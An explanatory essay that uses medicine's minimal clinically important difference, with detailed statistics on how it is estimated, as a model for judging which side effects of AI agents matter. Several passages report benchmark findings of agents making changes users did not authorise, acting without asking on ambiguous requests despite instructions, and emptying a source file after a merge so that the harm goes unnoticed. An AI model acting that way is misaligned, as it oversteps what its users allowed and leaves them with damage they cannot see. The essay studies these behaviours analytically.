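# Minimal clinically important differences as a model for judging which side effects of AI agents matter

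## What is a minimal clinically important difference, and why compare it with an AI agent's side effects?

A minimal clinically important difference (MCID) is the smallest change in a health score that patients regard as important. Clinicians and trial statisticians use it as a cut-off, because a treatment's effect can be real but too small to matter to patients. AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as sending email or changing files, raise a similar question. Much of what an agent does also changes things its user didn't ask it to change. Many of these side effects are trivial, and someone has to decide which ones matter.

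A heart-failure trial shows the medical problem. Yang, Henderson and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Finerenone on the KCCQ in Patients With HFmrEF/HFpEF*, compared the drug finerenone with placebo in 6,001 patients. The patients filled in the Kansas City Cardiomyopathy Questionnaire, 23 questions about symptoms and daily life over the previous two weeks, whose symptom score runs from 0 (worst) to 100 (best). After twelve months the finerenone group had gained 1.62 points more than the placebo group, and the difference was statistically significant. But the trial's own analysis plan counted 5 points as a "small" improvement, and Yang and colleagues conceded that the clinical importance of their result "might be debated". (The drug also cut deaths from heart disease and episodes of worsening heart failure, taken together, by 16%, so the case for it does not rest on the score alone.)

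*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a benchmark of email, calendar and ticket tasks, gives an example of an AI agent's side effects. In one type of task, a user asks the agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the workspace also holds an internal incident ticket about the same outage. Some agents send the reply and then comment on the ticket, which nobody asked for. Across 11 models, 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal also included a change the user had not authorised. That figure includes deliberately ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked first and any change counted as a violation. On the unambiguous tasks, the figure is 4.1%.

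The trial produced a number, and readers can disagree about whether it is big enough to matter. The benchmark records whether the agent overstepped its permission and, by design, does not measure how much the overstepping mattered.

### Scores, spread and significance

The heart-failure score is a patient-reported outcome, a measure of health taken directly from the patient's answers. Such measures exist because no scan shows how tired a person feels at the end of a day. But their units mean nothing in ordinary life. Most people have some idea what losing five kilos involves, but not what 1.62 points on this questionnaire would mean.

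One way to judge the size of the gain from finerenone is to compare it with the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between one person's score and the average. At the start of the trial the average was 67.0 and the standard deviation was 23.9, so scores of 44 and 90 were both unremarkable. The gain was about 7% of one standard deviation.

Why, then, was it significant? A significance test addresses only whether chance could easily have produced the difference. The reported P value, below 0.001, means that if the drug had no effect on scores, a gap this large would turn up in fewer than one such trial in a thousand. That probability depends heavily on the number of patients. For two groups of *n* patients each, the random error in the difference between their averages (its standard error) is about

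standard deviation × √(2/*n*)

With 3,000 patients a group and a standard deviation of 23.9, the standard error is 0.62 points. A difference of 1.62 is 2.6 times as large, well above the usual cut-off of 1.96. (The trial's analysis also used each patient's starting score, which made the estimate more precise.) With 100 patients a group, the standard error would be 3.4 points, and the same difference of 1.62 could easily be due to chance. With 300,000 a group, a difference of only 0.15 points would pass the test. Adding patients lets smaller differences pass without changing how any patient feels. A small trial can also miss larger differences. With 100 patients a group, a true difference of 5 points would fail the test more often than not.

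So a P value cannot show whether a difference is important, and the MCID is medicine's attempt to judge that separately. The review *Heart failure with mildly reduced and preserved ejection fraction* gives the MCID for this questionnaire as 5 points, but the figure is not settled. *The efficacy of finerenone on hierarchical composite endpoint analysed using win statistics* (Kondo, Jhund and colleagues, 2025), which covers the same trial, used 10 points for an improvement and 5 for a deterioration, following more recent estimates.

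An agent's activity log, like a very large trial, can reveal very small differences. Comparing files before and after a task can reveal every altered character, so changes are often easy to detect, but a list of them doesn't identify which ones anyone would care about.

### The 1989 definition, clause by clause

The phrase "minimal clinically important difference" dates from 1987, but most later work cites the definition that Jaeschke, Singer and Guyatt gave in *Measurement of health status: Ascertaining the minimal clinically important difference* (1989). They wanted to help trialists interpret quality-of-life scores and explain them to clinicians. They compared score changes with patients' own ratings of how much they had changed, and put the minimal important difference at about half a point per question on a seven-point scale. Their one-sentence definition has four parts.

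The definition of the MCID begins with "the smallest difference in score in the domain of interest". A domain is one aspect of health, such as breathlessness or fatigue. Each MCID is therefore a threshold on a particular scale, and there is no MCID for health in general.

The 1989 definition describes a minimal clinically important difference as one "which patients perceive as beneficial". It does not cover how much worse a patient must get before the worsening matters.

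The difference must also be one that would mandate "a change in the patient's management", which is a stricter requirement than being noticeable. If a patient feels slightly less breathless but sees no reason to switch drugs, the improvement doesn't meet this requirement. Jaeschke and colleagues thus tied a difference's importance to whether it is enough to change what someone does.

The last part, "in the absence of troublesome side effects and excessive cost", is a condition, so the MCID is the smallest benefit that would justify using a treatment with no drawbacks. An actual treatment may meet the MCID and still not be worth using. In the finerenone trial, about 14% of patients on the drug had a potassium level above 5.5 mmol/L, compared with 5 to 8% of those on placebo. An MCID for the symptom score does not reflect this difference.

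The MCID, medicine's best-known threshold of importance, applies to a treatment's intended effect, and its definition assumes there are no side effects. That makes it awkward to apply to the side effects of AI agents. An AI developer could still borrow its way of separating differences that matter from those that don't, but medicine has not used the MCID to do this for side effects.

*Unravelling the mystery of the ‘minimum important difference’* quotes the original definition beside a later, looser one by Schünemann. The later definition allows informed proxies to judge as well as patients, covers differences "either beneficial or harmful", and drops the condition about side effects and cost. "Harmful" here means only a worse score on the same scale, such as more breathlessness on a breathlessness questionnaire, so the definition still wouldn't cover raised potassium.

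Some current usage departs further from the 1989 definition. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) treats the MCID as the threshold below which a statistically significant result would not change practice. It notes that cancer specialists tend to set the MCID higher because their treatments are toxic, which means the threshold takes side effects into account. The guide also suggests a separate threshold for harm. In its example, a hazard ratio (the rate of bad events with the treatment divided by the rate without it) of 0.80 marks meaningful benefit and 1.25 marks meaningful harm. These two thresholds apply to the same outcome and are symmetric, since 1.25 is 1 divided by 0.80.

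### Competing names

Researchers have never agreed on what to call the concept. Flood, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Defining score interpretation thresholds for clinical outcome assessments*, found 39 terms in 318 articles that aimed to derive such thresholds. MCID appeared in 163 of them, "minimal important difference" (MID) in 76 and "minimal important change" (MIC) in 54. Many authors use the three interchangeably.

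Two of the distinctions have some substance. Jaeschke and colleagues dropped "clinically" in 1991 and adopted MID, because the threshold should rest on the patient's experience and not on a clinician's opinion. Some authors also reserve "change" for what happens to one person over time and "difference" for a gap between people or groups. The finerenone trial shows why that could matter. Kondo and colleagues report that average scores rose by 8.0 points on the drug and 6.4 on placebo. Both rises exceed 5 points, but the difference between them is only 1.6. Yet *Reliability of a German version of the Kansas City Cardiomyopathy Questionnaire* gives 5 points as the important difference both between groups and within individual patients.

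Removing "clinically" also draws attention to the word "important". Jeffrey Aronson, a clinical pharmacologist writing for the BMJ, asks for whom an important difference is important. A small improvement in the memory of someone with Alzheimer's disease may help the patient little but the family a great deal. A difference that helps one person can also hurt another. In screening data that Aronson cites, testing 1,000 people for lung cancer led to three fewer deaths from the disease, but also to 351 false alarms, which led to three major complications and one death. The question is hard to avoid with agents, because the person who gives the instruction is often not the person who receives the stray email.

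### What counts as an agent's side effect

Well before agents handled anyone's email, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described the problem using a robot whose task is to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase, because its objective gives it no reason to go around. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but the room also contains electrical sockets and walls, and nobody can list every possible disruption in advance. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no value to the others, so the agent may accept a major disruption for a tiny gain on its task.

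Here, a side effect is any effect of an agent's action other than the intended one, whether good, bad or negligible. Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be bad on average, because they disturb things people may have arranged to suit themselves, but did not think every side effect was worth preventing: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." They discussed several remedies, including penalties for changing the surroundings, but with all of them a designer still needs some way to tell which changes people mind.

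### Weighing an effect and reporting it

Two separate decisions depend on that account. When an agent chooses among possible actions, it or its designer must decide which side effects count against a plan, and how heavily. One of them must also decide which effects the agent should tell the user about, either by asking before it acts or by reporting them afterwards.

An effect that matters little when the agent chooses a plan may still be worth reporting. If the agent expects that the user would not mind the comment on the incident ticket, it should give the comment almost no weight in choosing a plan, but a one-line mention takes little effort and lets the user object if the agent has guessed wrong. Other effects deserve so much weight that the agent should choose a plan that avoids them, which leaves nothing to report. An agent that gives weight to every disturbance will get little done,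 and if it also reports every disturbance, its user will have trouble finding the ones that matter.

Reporting matters because users can miss side effects when the task itself was completed. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to append one file to another with a script that is safe to run twice. The agent merges the files correctly but then empties the source file, so that a repeat run has nothing left to add. A user who checks only the merged file will find nothing wrong. Across the benchmark, agents completed 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without the harm that the test looked for. Chen and colleagues had reworded the tasks to bring out such harms and kept cases where an agent had already caused one, so these are not rates for everyday use.

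Evidence from actual incidents supports the same conclusion, though less dramatically. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 207 incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or leaked files. In the reports that show what the user knew, 83% of users noticed the harm at once and 10% only later. Harm that nobody notices goes unreported, so the real share of harm noticed late or never is presumably higher.

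For some effects, telling the user afterwards is too late. If a user asks an agent to forward a colleague's "Q3 Plan" email and two emails have that subject, the agent needs to ask which one the user means before sending anything. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, models acted without asking in 38.8% of such ambiguous tasks, even though their instructions told them to ask.

### An analogy between separate literatures

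The comparison between MCIDs and agents' side effects is an analogy between two areas of research that developed separately. The medical work grew out of questionnaires and clinical trials, while the AI work grew out of the design of objectives and, more recently, benchmarks. Searches of preprints and the web in December 2026 found no study that had estimated an MCID for the side effects of AI agents.

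The closest examples found are thresholds that researchers chose themselves. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), a study of code that agents and humans submit for review, set in advance the smallest effects its authors would consider important, equivalent to about one percentage point in the share of review comments they were counting. They based one of the two bounds on the size of an effect in an earlier round of the study. This is sensible statistical practice, but it doesn't measure what a user would mind.

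*Beyond Explanation* (2026) comes closer, because its threshold determines when a person should look at what an algorithm has done. In systems that rank people, such as job applicants, a case goes to review if a test alteration moves someone's ranking by 15 percentile points or more. The paper sets the threshold at 15 partly because this is above the 2 to 5 points of random variation seen in informal tests, and partly because of reviewers' workload. A threshold of 10 would send about 40% of alterations to review, and a threshold of 20 about 8%. The 1989 definition does not consider the reader's time. The paper describes the figure as illustrative and recommends that adopters calibrate it for each domain with the people affected.

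## How do patients' own judgements of change produce a threshold?

In medicine, researchers usually calibrate a threshold with the people affected by running an anchor-based study. They record patients' questionnaire scores before and after a period of treatment, and ask the patients in ordinary words how much they have changed. The patients' answer is the anchor. The MCID is the change in score that goes with feeling a little better. Researchers have several ways to estimate that change, and the results can differ a lot.

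### The procedure

*Estimating the minimal important change of single-item measures* (Terluin, Pua and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses data from 411 people who had a knee replaced at a Dutch hospital. The score was each patient's answer to a single question, which asked them to rate their knee pain during activities over the past week from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. Patients answered it before surgery and again six months later. The second time, they also gave a global rating of change by answering "How has your pain changed since the surgery?", with seven possible answers from "very much deteriorated" to "very much improved".

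The researchers then calculated each patient's change in score, sorted the patients into "improved" and "not improved" by their global rating, and estimated the change in score that separates the two groups. One method put this threshold at 17 points and another at 21.

To sort patients, researchers have to choose which answers count as improved. They normally include "a little better" and anything higher. In the knee study, almost everyone reported at least a little improvement, which left hardly anyone to compare them with. Terluin and colleagues therefore counted only patients who answered "much improved" or higher, and they acknowledge that their threshold may be larger than minimal.

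Terwee, Peipert and colleagues (2021) give requirements for a sound study in *Minimal important change (MIC)*. It should have at least 100 patients, and ideally about half of them should improve. The global rating should cover the same thing as the questionnaire, so in a study of a fatigue questionnaire, patients should rate how much their fatigue has changed. The ratings should correlate with the changes in score by at least 0.30, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If patients who say they are better have gained no more points than the others, no threshold can separate the two groups.

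Terwee and colleagues assume that each patient has a personal threshold for an important change, and they define the MCID as the average of these thresholds. Studies of this kind don't observe personal thresholds directly. If a patient gains 12 points and reports feeling a little better, researchers can infer only that the patient's threshold is probably below 12. They need many such patients and a statistical method to estimate the average.

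### The studies of 1989 and 1994

The half-point figure that Jaeschke and colleagues published in 1989 came from three studies in which patients with chronic heart and lung disease answered questionnaires about breathlessness, fatigue and emotional function. The figure is an average change per question, so a patient can reach it by moving one step on half of the questions. When the answers are added up, this equals 2 points on a four-question scale and 3.5 points on a seven-question one.

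Jaeschke and colleagues presented this as a plausible range, not an exact value. They also estimated ranges for moderate and large changes. A later BMJ article by Guyatt's group, *Interpreting treatment effects in randomised trials*, put a moderate difference at about 1.0 per question.

Juniper, Guyatt and colleagues (1994), in *Determining a minimal important change in a disease-specific quality of life questionnaire*, tested whether the half-point threshold held in another disease, across different aspects of that disease, and for patients who got worse as well as those who got better. They assessed 39 adults with asthma at the start, at four weeks and at eight weeks, using an asthma questionnaire and a global rating of change. The minimal important difference was again very close to 0.5 per question, ranging from 0.42 to 0.58 across the overall score and its three parts (activities, emotions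 and symptoms). Moderate changes were around 1.0, and large ones were above 1.5. The figures for improvement and deterioration were very similar.

The agreement is good, but it comes from few people. Three assessments of 39 patients give at most 78 four-week changes, which the researchers had to divide among all the possible ratings, from much worse to much better. The same patients also answered all three parts of the questionnaire over the same eight weeks, so the three results are not independent.

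Terwee and colleagues cite several studies in which the threshold for getting better differs from the threshold for getting worse. *How is the minimal clinically important difference established* (Mouelhi, Jouve and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 47 studies and concluded that direction usually made little difference, though in one study of breast cancer patients the estimates were 0.51 to 1.27 for improvement and 0.71 to 1.56 for decline. For side effects, the threshold for getting worse is more relevant, but researchers have less evidence about it.

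The half-point threshold is still in use. *Interstitial lung disease fatigue and breathlessness (ILD-FAB) programme*, a 2026 feasibility study, calls a threshold of 0.5 per question "widely accepted" for the respiratory questionnaire it used.

### From ratings to a number

The simplest estimator is the average change among patients who chose "a little better":

MCID = mean change in the "a little better" group

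This method is also the most common. Terwee and colleagues examined 28 anchor-based studies of PROMIS, a large family of American health questionnaires, and 24 of them used some version of it. But everyone in this group has, by their own account, already passed the threshold, so their average change should be above it. Errors in the global ratings bias the estimate downwards, but the two biases don't necessarily cancel out. The group is also often small, which makes the estimate imprecise.

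Scores can also drift among people who report no change. Revicki, Cella and colleagues (2006), in *Responsiveness and minimal important differences for patient reported outcomes*, suggest subtracting that drift:

MCID = mean change in the "a little better" group − mean change in the "no change" group

Terwee and colleagues object that this measures a difference between two groups of patients, and not how much one patient must change.

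Another approach borrows from the evaluation of diagnostic tests. Researchers treat the change in score as a test for whether the patient feels improved, and try every possible cut-off. Sensitivity is the share of improved patients whose change passes the cut-off, and specificity is the share of the other patients whose change does not. The MCID is the cut-off with the highest value of

sensitivity + specificity − 1

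This method uses data from all the patients and estimates a boundary instead of an average. But its result can depend on a few patients near the cut-off, and it is biased unless about half of the patients improved.

The estimator that Terwee and colleagues recommend, which Terluin helped to develop, uses logistic regression. This fits a smooth curve to the probability that a patient with a given change in score will report feeling improved. If *x* is the change in score, the fitted equation is

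ln(odds of being improved) = *C* + *Bx*

where the odds are the probability of being improved divided by the probability of not being improved, and *C* and *B* are numbers estimated from the data. Before anyone looks at a patient's score, the best guess at these odds comes from the share of the whole sample that improved, *p*. A large gain in score raises the odds above *p*/(1 − *p*), and a small gain or a loss lowers them. The MCID is the change that leaves the odds where they were, which is also the change that is equally likely to occur in either group:

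MCID = [ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) − *C*] / *B*

This is more precise than the best cut-off, but it is also biased when *p* is far from one half. If most patients in a study have gained a lot, the average gain is higher even among those who report no improvement, and the estimated boundary moves up with it. Researchers therefore subtract a correction. Uchida, Shirakawa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically meaningful changes in functional independence among older patients with subacute stroke*, used the older version:

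correction = (0.090 + 0.103 × *r*) × *SD* × ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

Here *SD* is the standard deviation of the changes in score and *r* is their correlation with the improved/not improved grouping. When exactly half of the patients improve, the logarithm is zero and so is the correction. The newer version, which Terluin and colleagues give, also allows for random error in the global ratings:

correction = (0.8/*reliability* − 0.5) × *r* × *SD* × ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

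A reliability of 1 would mean the ratings contained no random error. Terluin's group obtained the constants 0.8 and 0.5 from simulations in which they knew the true threshold.

### An invented example

In this invented example, twenty patients complete a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100 before and after treatment, then give a global rating of change.

| Global rating | Patients | Changes in score (invented) | Mean change |
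|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 | −5, 0, 0, 5, 10 | 2 |
| A little better | 5 | 0, 5, 10, 10, 15 | 8 |
| Much better | 10 | 15, 15, 15, 20, 20, 20, 25, 25, 30, 30 | 21.5 |

The mean change in the "a little better" group is 8 points. Subtracting the 2 points gained by the "no change" group leaves 6.

The cut-off method counts the 15 patients who chose "a little better" or "much better" as improved. A cut-off of 7.5 picks out 13 of those 15 and correctly excludes 4 of the other 5, so sensitivity plus specificity minus one is 0.87 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.67. A cut-off of 12.5 picks out only 11 of the 15 but excludes all 5 others, which gives 0.73 + 1 − 1 = 0.73. No other cut-off does better, so the MCID is 12.5. This result depends on a single patient, because the best cut-off would have been 7.5 if the "no change" patient who gained 10 points had gained 5.

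Logistic regression on the same data gives *C* = −1.21 and *B* = 0.270. Three-quarters of the patients improved, so the odds of improvement are 3 and their logarithm is 1.10. The uncorrected MCID is (1.10 + 1.21)/0.270, or 8.6 points. The changes have a standard deviation of 10.3, and their correlation with the grouping is 0.65. The older correction subtracts 1.8 points, giving an MCID of 6.8. The newer one, with an assumed reliability of 0.8, subtracts 3.7 points from the uncorrected MCID, giving 4.9.

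| Method | MCID in the invented data | Patients whose change reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of "a little better" | 8 | 14 of 20 |
| That mean minus the "no change" mean | 6 | 14 of 20 |
| Best cut-off | 12.5 | 11 of 20 |
| Logistic regression, uncorrected | 8.6 | 14 of 20 |
| Logistic regression, older correction | 6.8 | 14 of 20 |
| Logistic regression, newer correction | 4.9 | 16 of 20 |

The highest estimate is more than twice the lowest, although the patients and their answers are the same throughout. The share of responders (patients whose change passes the threshold) runs from 55% to 80%. The assumed reliability also has a large effect. With everything else unchanged, a reliability of 0.5 would bring the newer estimate down to 0.5 points, which is barely a change at all. (In practice, less reliable ratings would usually also correlate less with the scores, and that would make the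 correction smaller.)

Twenty patients are far too few for a real study, but larger studies show similar spreads between methods. In *Minimal important change of the Western Ontario Osteoarthritis of the Shoulder (WOOS)*, the mean-change method gave a threshold of 18.6 points, the best cut-off gave 26.7 and uncorrected logistic regression gave 30.2. The newer correction, based on an estimated reliability of only 0.4, reduced the regression figure to 13.3. This method has the best theoretical case, but its estimate was the least certain here. The 95% confidence interval ran from −6.2 to 23.3, so the data could not rule out a threshold of zero.

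### What researchers use as anchors

Zhang, Xi and Huang (2023), in *The anchor design of anchor-based method*, reviewed 340 studies and found that 99% used an anchor based on somebody's judgement. Only 6% used an objective anchor, such as a laboratory result or a clinical event, and most of those also used a judgement-based one. Two-thirds of the studies used patients' ratings of change or their satisfaction with treatment. In the smaller review by Mouelhi and colleagues, 41 studies used anchors, and 30 of those relied only on the patient's viewpoint.

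Global ratings of change usually offer 5, 7 or 15 answers. The 15-point version runs from −7, "a very great deal worse", to +7, "a very great deal better". Researchers typically count +2 ("a little better") and +3 ("somewhat better") as minimal improvement, and treat +1 ("hardly any better at all") as no change. On the 7-point version, some researchers count even "much better" as minimal. Mouelhi and colleagues point out that when the MCID is the difference between neighbouring answers, offering more answers makes each step smaller and so lowers the MCID.

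Patients use these ratings to report how much they have changed, and researchers then assume that "a little better" means importantly better. Harris, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Anchor questions to improve patient-reported outcome measure interpretability*, studied a question that directly covers importance. One of its answers is "Somewhat better, but enough to be an important improvement", and another describes a very small improvement that is not enough to be important. In interviews, 18 patients who had had a knee or hip replaced thought aloud as they answered, and generally found the question relevant and understandable. They had more trouble with a question about whether the treatment had failed, partly because its wording was ambiguous.

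A second questionnaire can also serve as the anchor if it already has an accepted threshold. Medicine usually applies the MCID only to a treatment's intended effects, but *Identification of meaningful individual-level change thresholds for worsening* uses this method for the side effects of cancer treatment, which patients report on a questionnaire called the PRO-CTCAE. The study counts patients as worse if their score on a related scale of a general cancer questionnaire worsens by at least 10 points within three months. It then uses logistic regression to find the matching change in the side-effect score. The result is a threshold for how much a symptom must worsen in one patient to be meaningful, and its validity depends on that of the 10-point rule.

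Some anchors are events or abilities that need little explanation. On one widely used scale of physical function, 32% of people who score 40 can walk a block without difficulty, compared with 50% of those who score 50 and 79% of those who score 60. In *How a well-grounded minimal important difference can enhance transparency of labelling claims*, Brożek, Guyatt and Schünemann (2006) use these figures to show that an anchor can make scores meaningful without producing a threshold. A reader can decide whether a rise from 50% to 79% in the share of people who can walk a block without difficulty is worth having.

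Uchida and colleagues used discharge home as their anchor because their hospital records contained no global ratings. They studied 277 older stroke patients on a Japanese rehabilitation ward and compared the 187 who went home with the 90 who went elsewhere, mostly to nursing homes. Therapists scored how much help each patient needed. For physical tasks, the best cut-off was 11.5 points, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 30.5. Logistic regression gave 19.9, or 18.6 after the older correction, with much narrower intervals.

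The narrow intervals are misleading if the anchor is weak. For thinking and communication, the correlation between going home and the change in score was only 0.02, yet the study still reports an MCID of 4 points, close to the ward's average gain of 4.3. When patients who went home and those who did not barely differ in how much their scores changed, the estimated boundary between them will tend to fall near the average change of the whole sample, whatever patients consider important. Uchida and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations were below 0.30 but suggest that the corrected method may still work, which is hard to believe when the correlation is 0.02. In the review by Zhang and colleagues, 49% of studies did not test how well the anchor matched the scores.

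Researchers can also avoid follow-up by using vignettes, short descriptions of hypothetical patients that each correspond to a known score. Patients compare pairs of vignettes and say whether moving from one state to the other would be an important change. Terwee and colleagues found three PROMIS studies that did this. The method doesn't depend on memory, but patients have to judge changes they may never have experienced.

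### Patients or clinicians

Brożek and colleagues argue that patients should be the first choice as judges of change. If a questionnaire measures something because it is important to patients, patients should also decide which changes in it are important. Clinicians may overestimate the effects of treatment, and patients and their proxies often disagree about the patient's health. Brożek and colleagues would turn to proxies only when patients cannot make decisions about their care or would rather leave those decisions to someone else. Revicki and colleagues also give the patient's view the most weight, and use the clinician's view to confirm it.

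Whether patients or experts judge the change probably affects the size of the threshold. The ILD-FAB study notes, without giving figures, that patients typically set lower thresholds than experts do. A threshold set by experts could therefore make a treatment look useless even though patients would have valued it. Consistent with this, *The Meaning and Reliability of Minimal Important Differences (MIDs)*, a review of measures that doctors use to score skin disease, found that in 12 of 29 cases the supposedly minimal difference was a substantial change in severity as judged by physicians.

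Relying on patients has drawbacks too. They can judge only what they notice, and nobody feels a fall of 2 mmHg in blood pressure. Brożek and colleagues use this example to show that a change too small to matter in one person can prevent many strokes across a population. Their definition of the MCID rules out estimates for measurements remote from patients' experience, such as lung-function tests. A doctor may also call a change meaningful because it alters the prognosis, which the patient may have no way of knowing. Users of AI agents are sometimes in the same position, as with the agent that merged two files and then emptied one of them.

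The 1989 definition required a difference large enough to justify changing the patient's management, but patients giving a global rating are not asked about management. Even the question that Harris and colleagues studied, which covers importance, does not cover what the patient would do as a result. Most published MCIDs therefore measure a change that patients notice and describe as small, and its link to a decision is assumed.

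Zhang and colleagues prefer objective anchors where possible, because patients' memories of how they used to feel are unreliable. An event such as going home doesn't depend on memory, but someone still has to decide that it is important. In the stroke study, the researchers decided this without asking the 277 patients, relying partly on earlier findings that many older people prefer to go home.

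## Why do estimates for the same questionnaire disagree, and how are they graded?

The research group that introduced the MCID soon published a second value, little more than half the first. In 1989, Jaeschke, Singer and Guyatt put the threshold at about half a point per question. In 1991, Jaeschke, Guyatt and colleagues put it at 0.29 in *Interpreting changes in quality-of-life score in N of 1 randomized trials*. The newer figure came from 32 trials, each on a single patient with a chronic disease who alternated between periods on a drug and periods on a placebo or another drug. Global ratings measured how different the two periods in each pair were. Moderate differences corresponded to about 0.66 points per question and marked ones to about 1.09.

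On a four-question scale, the threshold is therefore 2 points by the first estimate and about 1.2 by the second, so a drug that improves the score by 1.5 points meets only the second. The study designs may explain part of the gap, since the 1989 studies measured changes over time and the later trials compared two treatments in the same person.

Such disagreements are common. In *Evaluating the credibility of anchor based estimates of minimal important differences*, Devji, Carrasco-Labra and colleagues (2020) drew on an inventory of 3,389 anchor-based estimates and often found several for the same questionnaire, sometimes with widely different values. The choice of estimator explains some of the variation, as the invented example showed, but patients' memories, the anchors and the treatments also contribute.

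### Memory

To give a global rating of change, patients have to remember how they used to feel, which they find difficult. According to Devji and colleagues, patients can often remember an earlier state for up to four weeks. Over several months they become more likely to confuse how much they have changed with how they feel now. The patients in the Dutch knee study gave their ratings six months after surgery.

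The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, gives drug companies a similar warning. Its draft guidance *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2023) calls this problem "present state bias". A patient who feels well today may report a large improvement even if they felt nearly as well before treatment.

Researchers can look for this bias by correlating the ratings with the scores. Suppose starting and follow-up scores have the same spread and a correlation of 0.5. The table gives the correlations that would follow if patients remembered perfectly, and if they rated only their present state.

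| What the ratings reflect | Correlation with starting score | Correlation with follow-up score | Correlation with change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true change | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Only the present state | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Even in the second case, the ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with the change in score, because people who end up well have improved more on average. That is well above the minimum of 0.30 that Terwee and colleagues set. To detect the bias, researchers also need the ratings' correlations with the starting and follow-up scores, but only 3% of the studies in the inventory evaluated them.

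### Weak anchors and large steps

Researchers also disagree about how closely an anchor must correlate with the score. Devji and colleagues ask for a correlation of at least 0.5, while Terwee and colleagues accept 0.30. An anchor correlated at 0.30 accounts for only 9% of the variation in patients' changes, compared with 25% at 0.5. With a weak anchor, two studies of the same questionnaire can produce different thresholds largely by chance.

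Researchers can get the wrong threshold from a good anchor if they pick the wrong category. *The minimal important difference of patient-reported outcome measures* (Barbosa-Silva, Calixtre and colleagues, 2024) reviewed thresholds for questionnaires about urinary incontinence in women. For one quality-of-life questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, a single study used the same anchor at six weeks to get 2 points for patients who had improved slightly and 13 for those who had improved a great deal. Only the 2-point figure fits the definition of a minimal difference.

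The choice affects how many patients a trial needs, because that number is inversely proportional to the square of the difference the trial must detect. A trial designed to detect a difference of 2 points needs about 42 times as many patients as one designed to detect 13. Barbosa-Silva and colleagues criticise a published guide to sample sizes for incontinence trials because its calculations included patients who felt "very much better".

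Anchors that don't record patients' opinions can have the same fault. Devji and colleagues describe a study that set a threshold for a questionnaire on physical activities by comparing people who lost at least 5% of their weight with people who lost less. The first group could include people who had lost 10%, 30% or 50%, so the threshold might represent a small, moderate or large difference. The researchers also didn't know whether someone who had lost 6% considered that loss important.

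### Starting severity and direction

Using a single threshold also assumes that the same gain matters equally wherever a patient starts. If the threshold is 4 points, a fall in symptom score from 15 to 11 must matter as much as a fall from 5 to 1. The FDA wants companies to check this assumption, and allows different thresholds for different starting scores if the assumption doesn't hold. In its hypothetical example, the threshold ranges from 2 to 8 points and is larger for patients whose symptoms were milder at the start. Olsen and colleagues found in a 2018 review, cited by Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, that thresholds in chronic pain vary considerably with starting pain and with the method used.

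Checking this by dividing patients by their starting scores and estimating a threshold for each group can produce a difference where none exists. Every score contains some random error. The patients with the worst starting scores include many who happened to answer on a bad day, and their next scores will tend to be better even if their health has not changed. In that group, even people who report no change will show a gain, which pushes the estimated threshold up. The FDA refers companies to a 2021 paper on this problem by Terluin and others, whose title includes "Don't Stratify on the Baseline Score!"

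Scores near the ends of a scale also cause problems. A patient who starts 3 points from the best possible score cannot gain 4, however much better they feel. FDA's *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2025), a set of slides from a September 2025 workshop, warns that having many patients at the floor or ceiling of a scale can hide a real treatment effect. But enrolling only people with extreme scores makes patients appear to improve more than they have, again because of random error.

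The FDA also wants companies to check whether improvement and worsening need the same threshold. The evidence is mixed, as the asthma and breast cancer studies showed, and limited, because few patients get worse in studies of effective treatments.

Anchors can also be cruder for worsening than for improvement. In a back-pain study that Devji and colleagues criticise, patients could answer "much better", "better", "unchanged" or "worse". The researchers based their threshold for deterioration on everyone who chose "worse", whether they were slightly or much worse.

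### The treatment under study

Researchers use an MCID to compare treatments, so it should not depend on which treatment patients received in the study that estimated it. *Anchor-based minimal important difference values are often sensitive to the distribution* (Vach and Saxer, 2024) turns this into a testable requirement. If patients in two studies translate changes in score into ratings in exactly the same way, a sound method should give the same threshold in both, apart from chance, even if one study uses a more effective treatment and its patients gain more on average. For example, 60% of patients who gain 3 points might report an improvement in each study.

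Vach and Saxer applied six methods to simulated studies of 123 patients. They fixed the relationship between scores and ratings so that half of the patients who gained about 2.5 points would report an improvement. They varied the average gain from 0 to 6 points and the standard deviation of the gains, which gave sixteen combinations. For each combination, they averaged the results of 1,000 simulated studies. The table shows how much the estimates from five of the methods changed as the average gain rose from 0 to 6.

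| Method | Estimates when the standard deviation was 2 | Estimates when it was 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best cut-off | Under 1 to over 5 | Under 2 to 4 |
| Logistic regression, uncorrected | Under 1 to over 5 | Under 2 to 4 |
| Mean of "a little better" | 0 to 4 | 0 to about 1.5 |
| Logistic regression, older correction | About 1 to 4.5 | About 2 to 3 |
| Change at which half report improvement | About 2.5 | About 2.5 |

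Estimates from the sixth method, which subtracts the mean of the "no change" group from the mean of the "a little better" group, hardly changed with the average gain. They did change with the standard deviation, and ranged from 1 to 4. Only the last method in the table met the requirement. The three traditional methods that failed (the best cut-off, the mean change and the difference between means) account for 89% of published calculations based on changes in score, according to a survey that Vach and Saxer cite.

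The equation for logistic regression shows why one method passes. The uncorrected estimate is [ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) − *C*]/*B*, and *p*, the share of patients who improved, rises when a treatment works well. If researchers instead look for the change at which a patient is as likely as not to report an improvement, the term containing *p* disappears:

MCID = −*C*/*B*

In the invented example, this gives 1.21/0.270, or 4.5 points, lower than all six earlier estimates. The uncorrected method had raised the threshold to 8.6 because three-quarters of the patients had improved.

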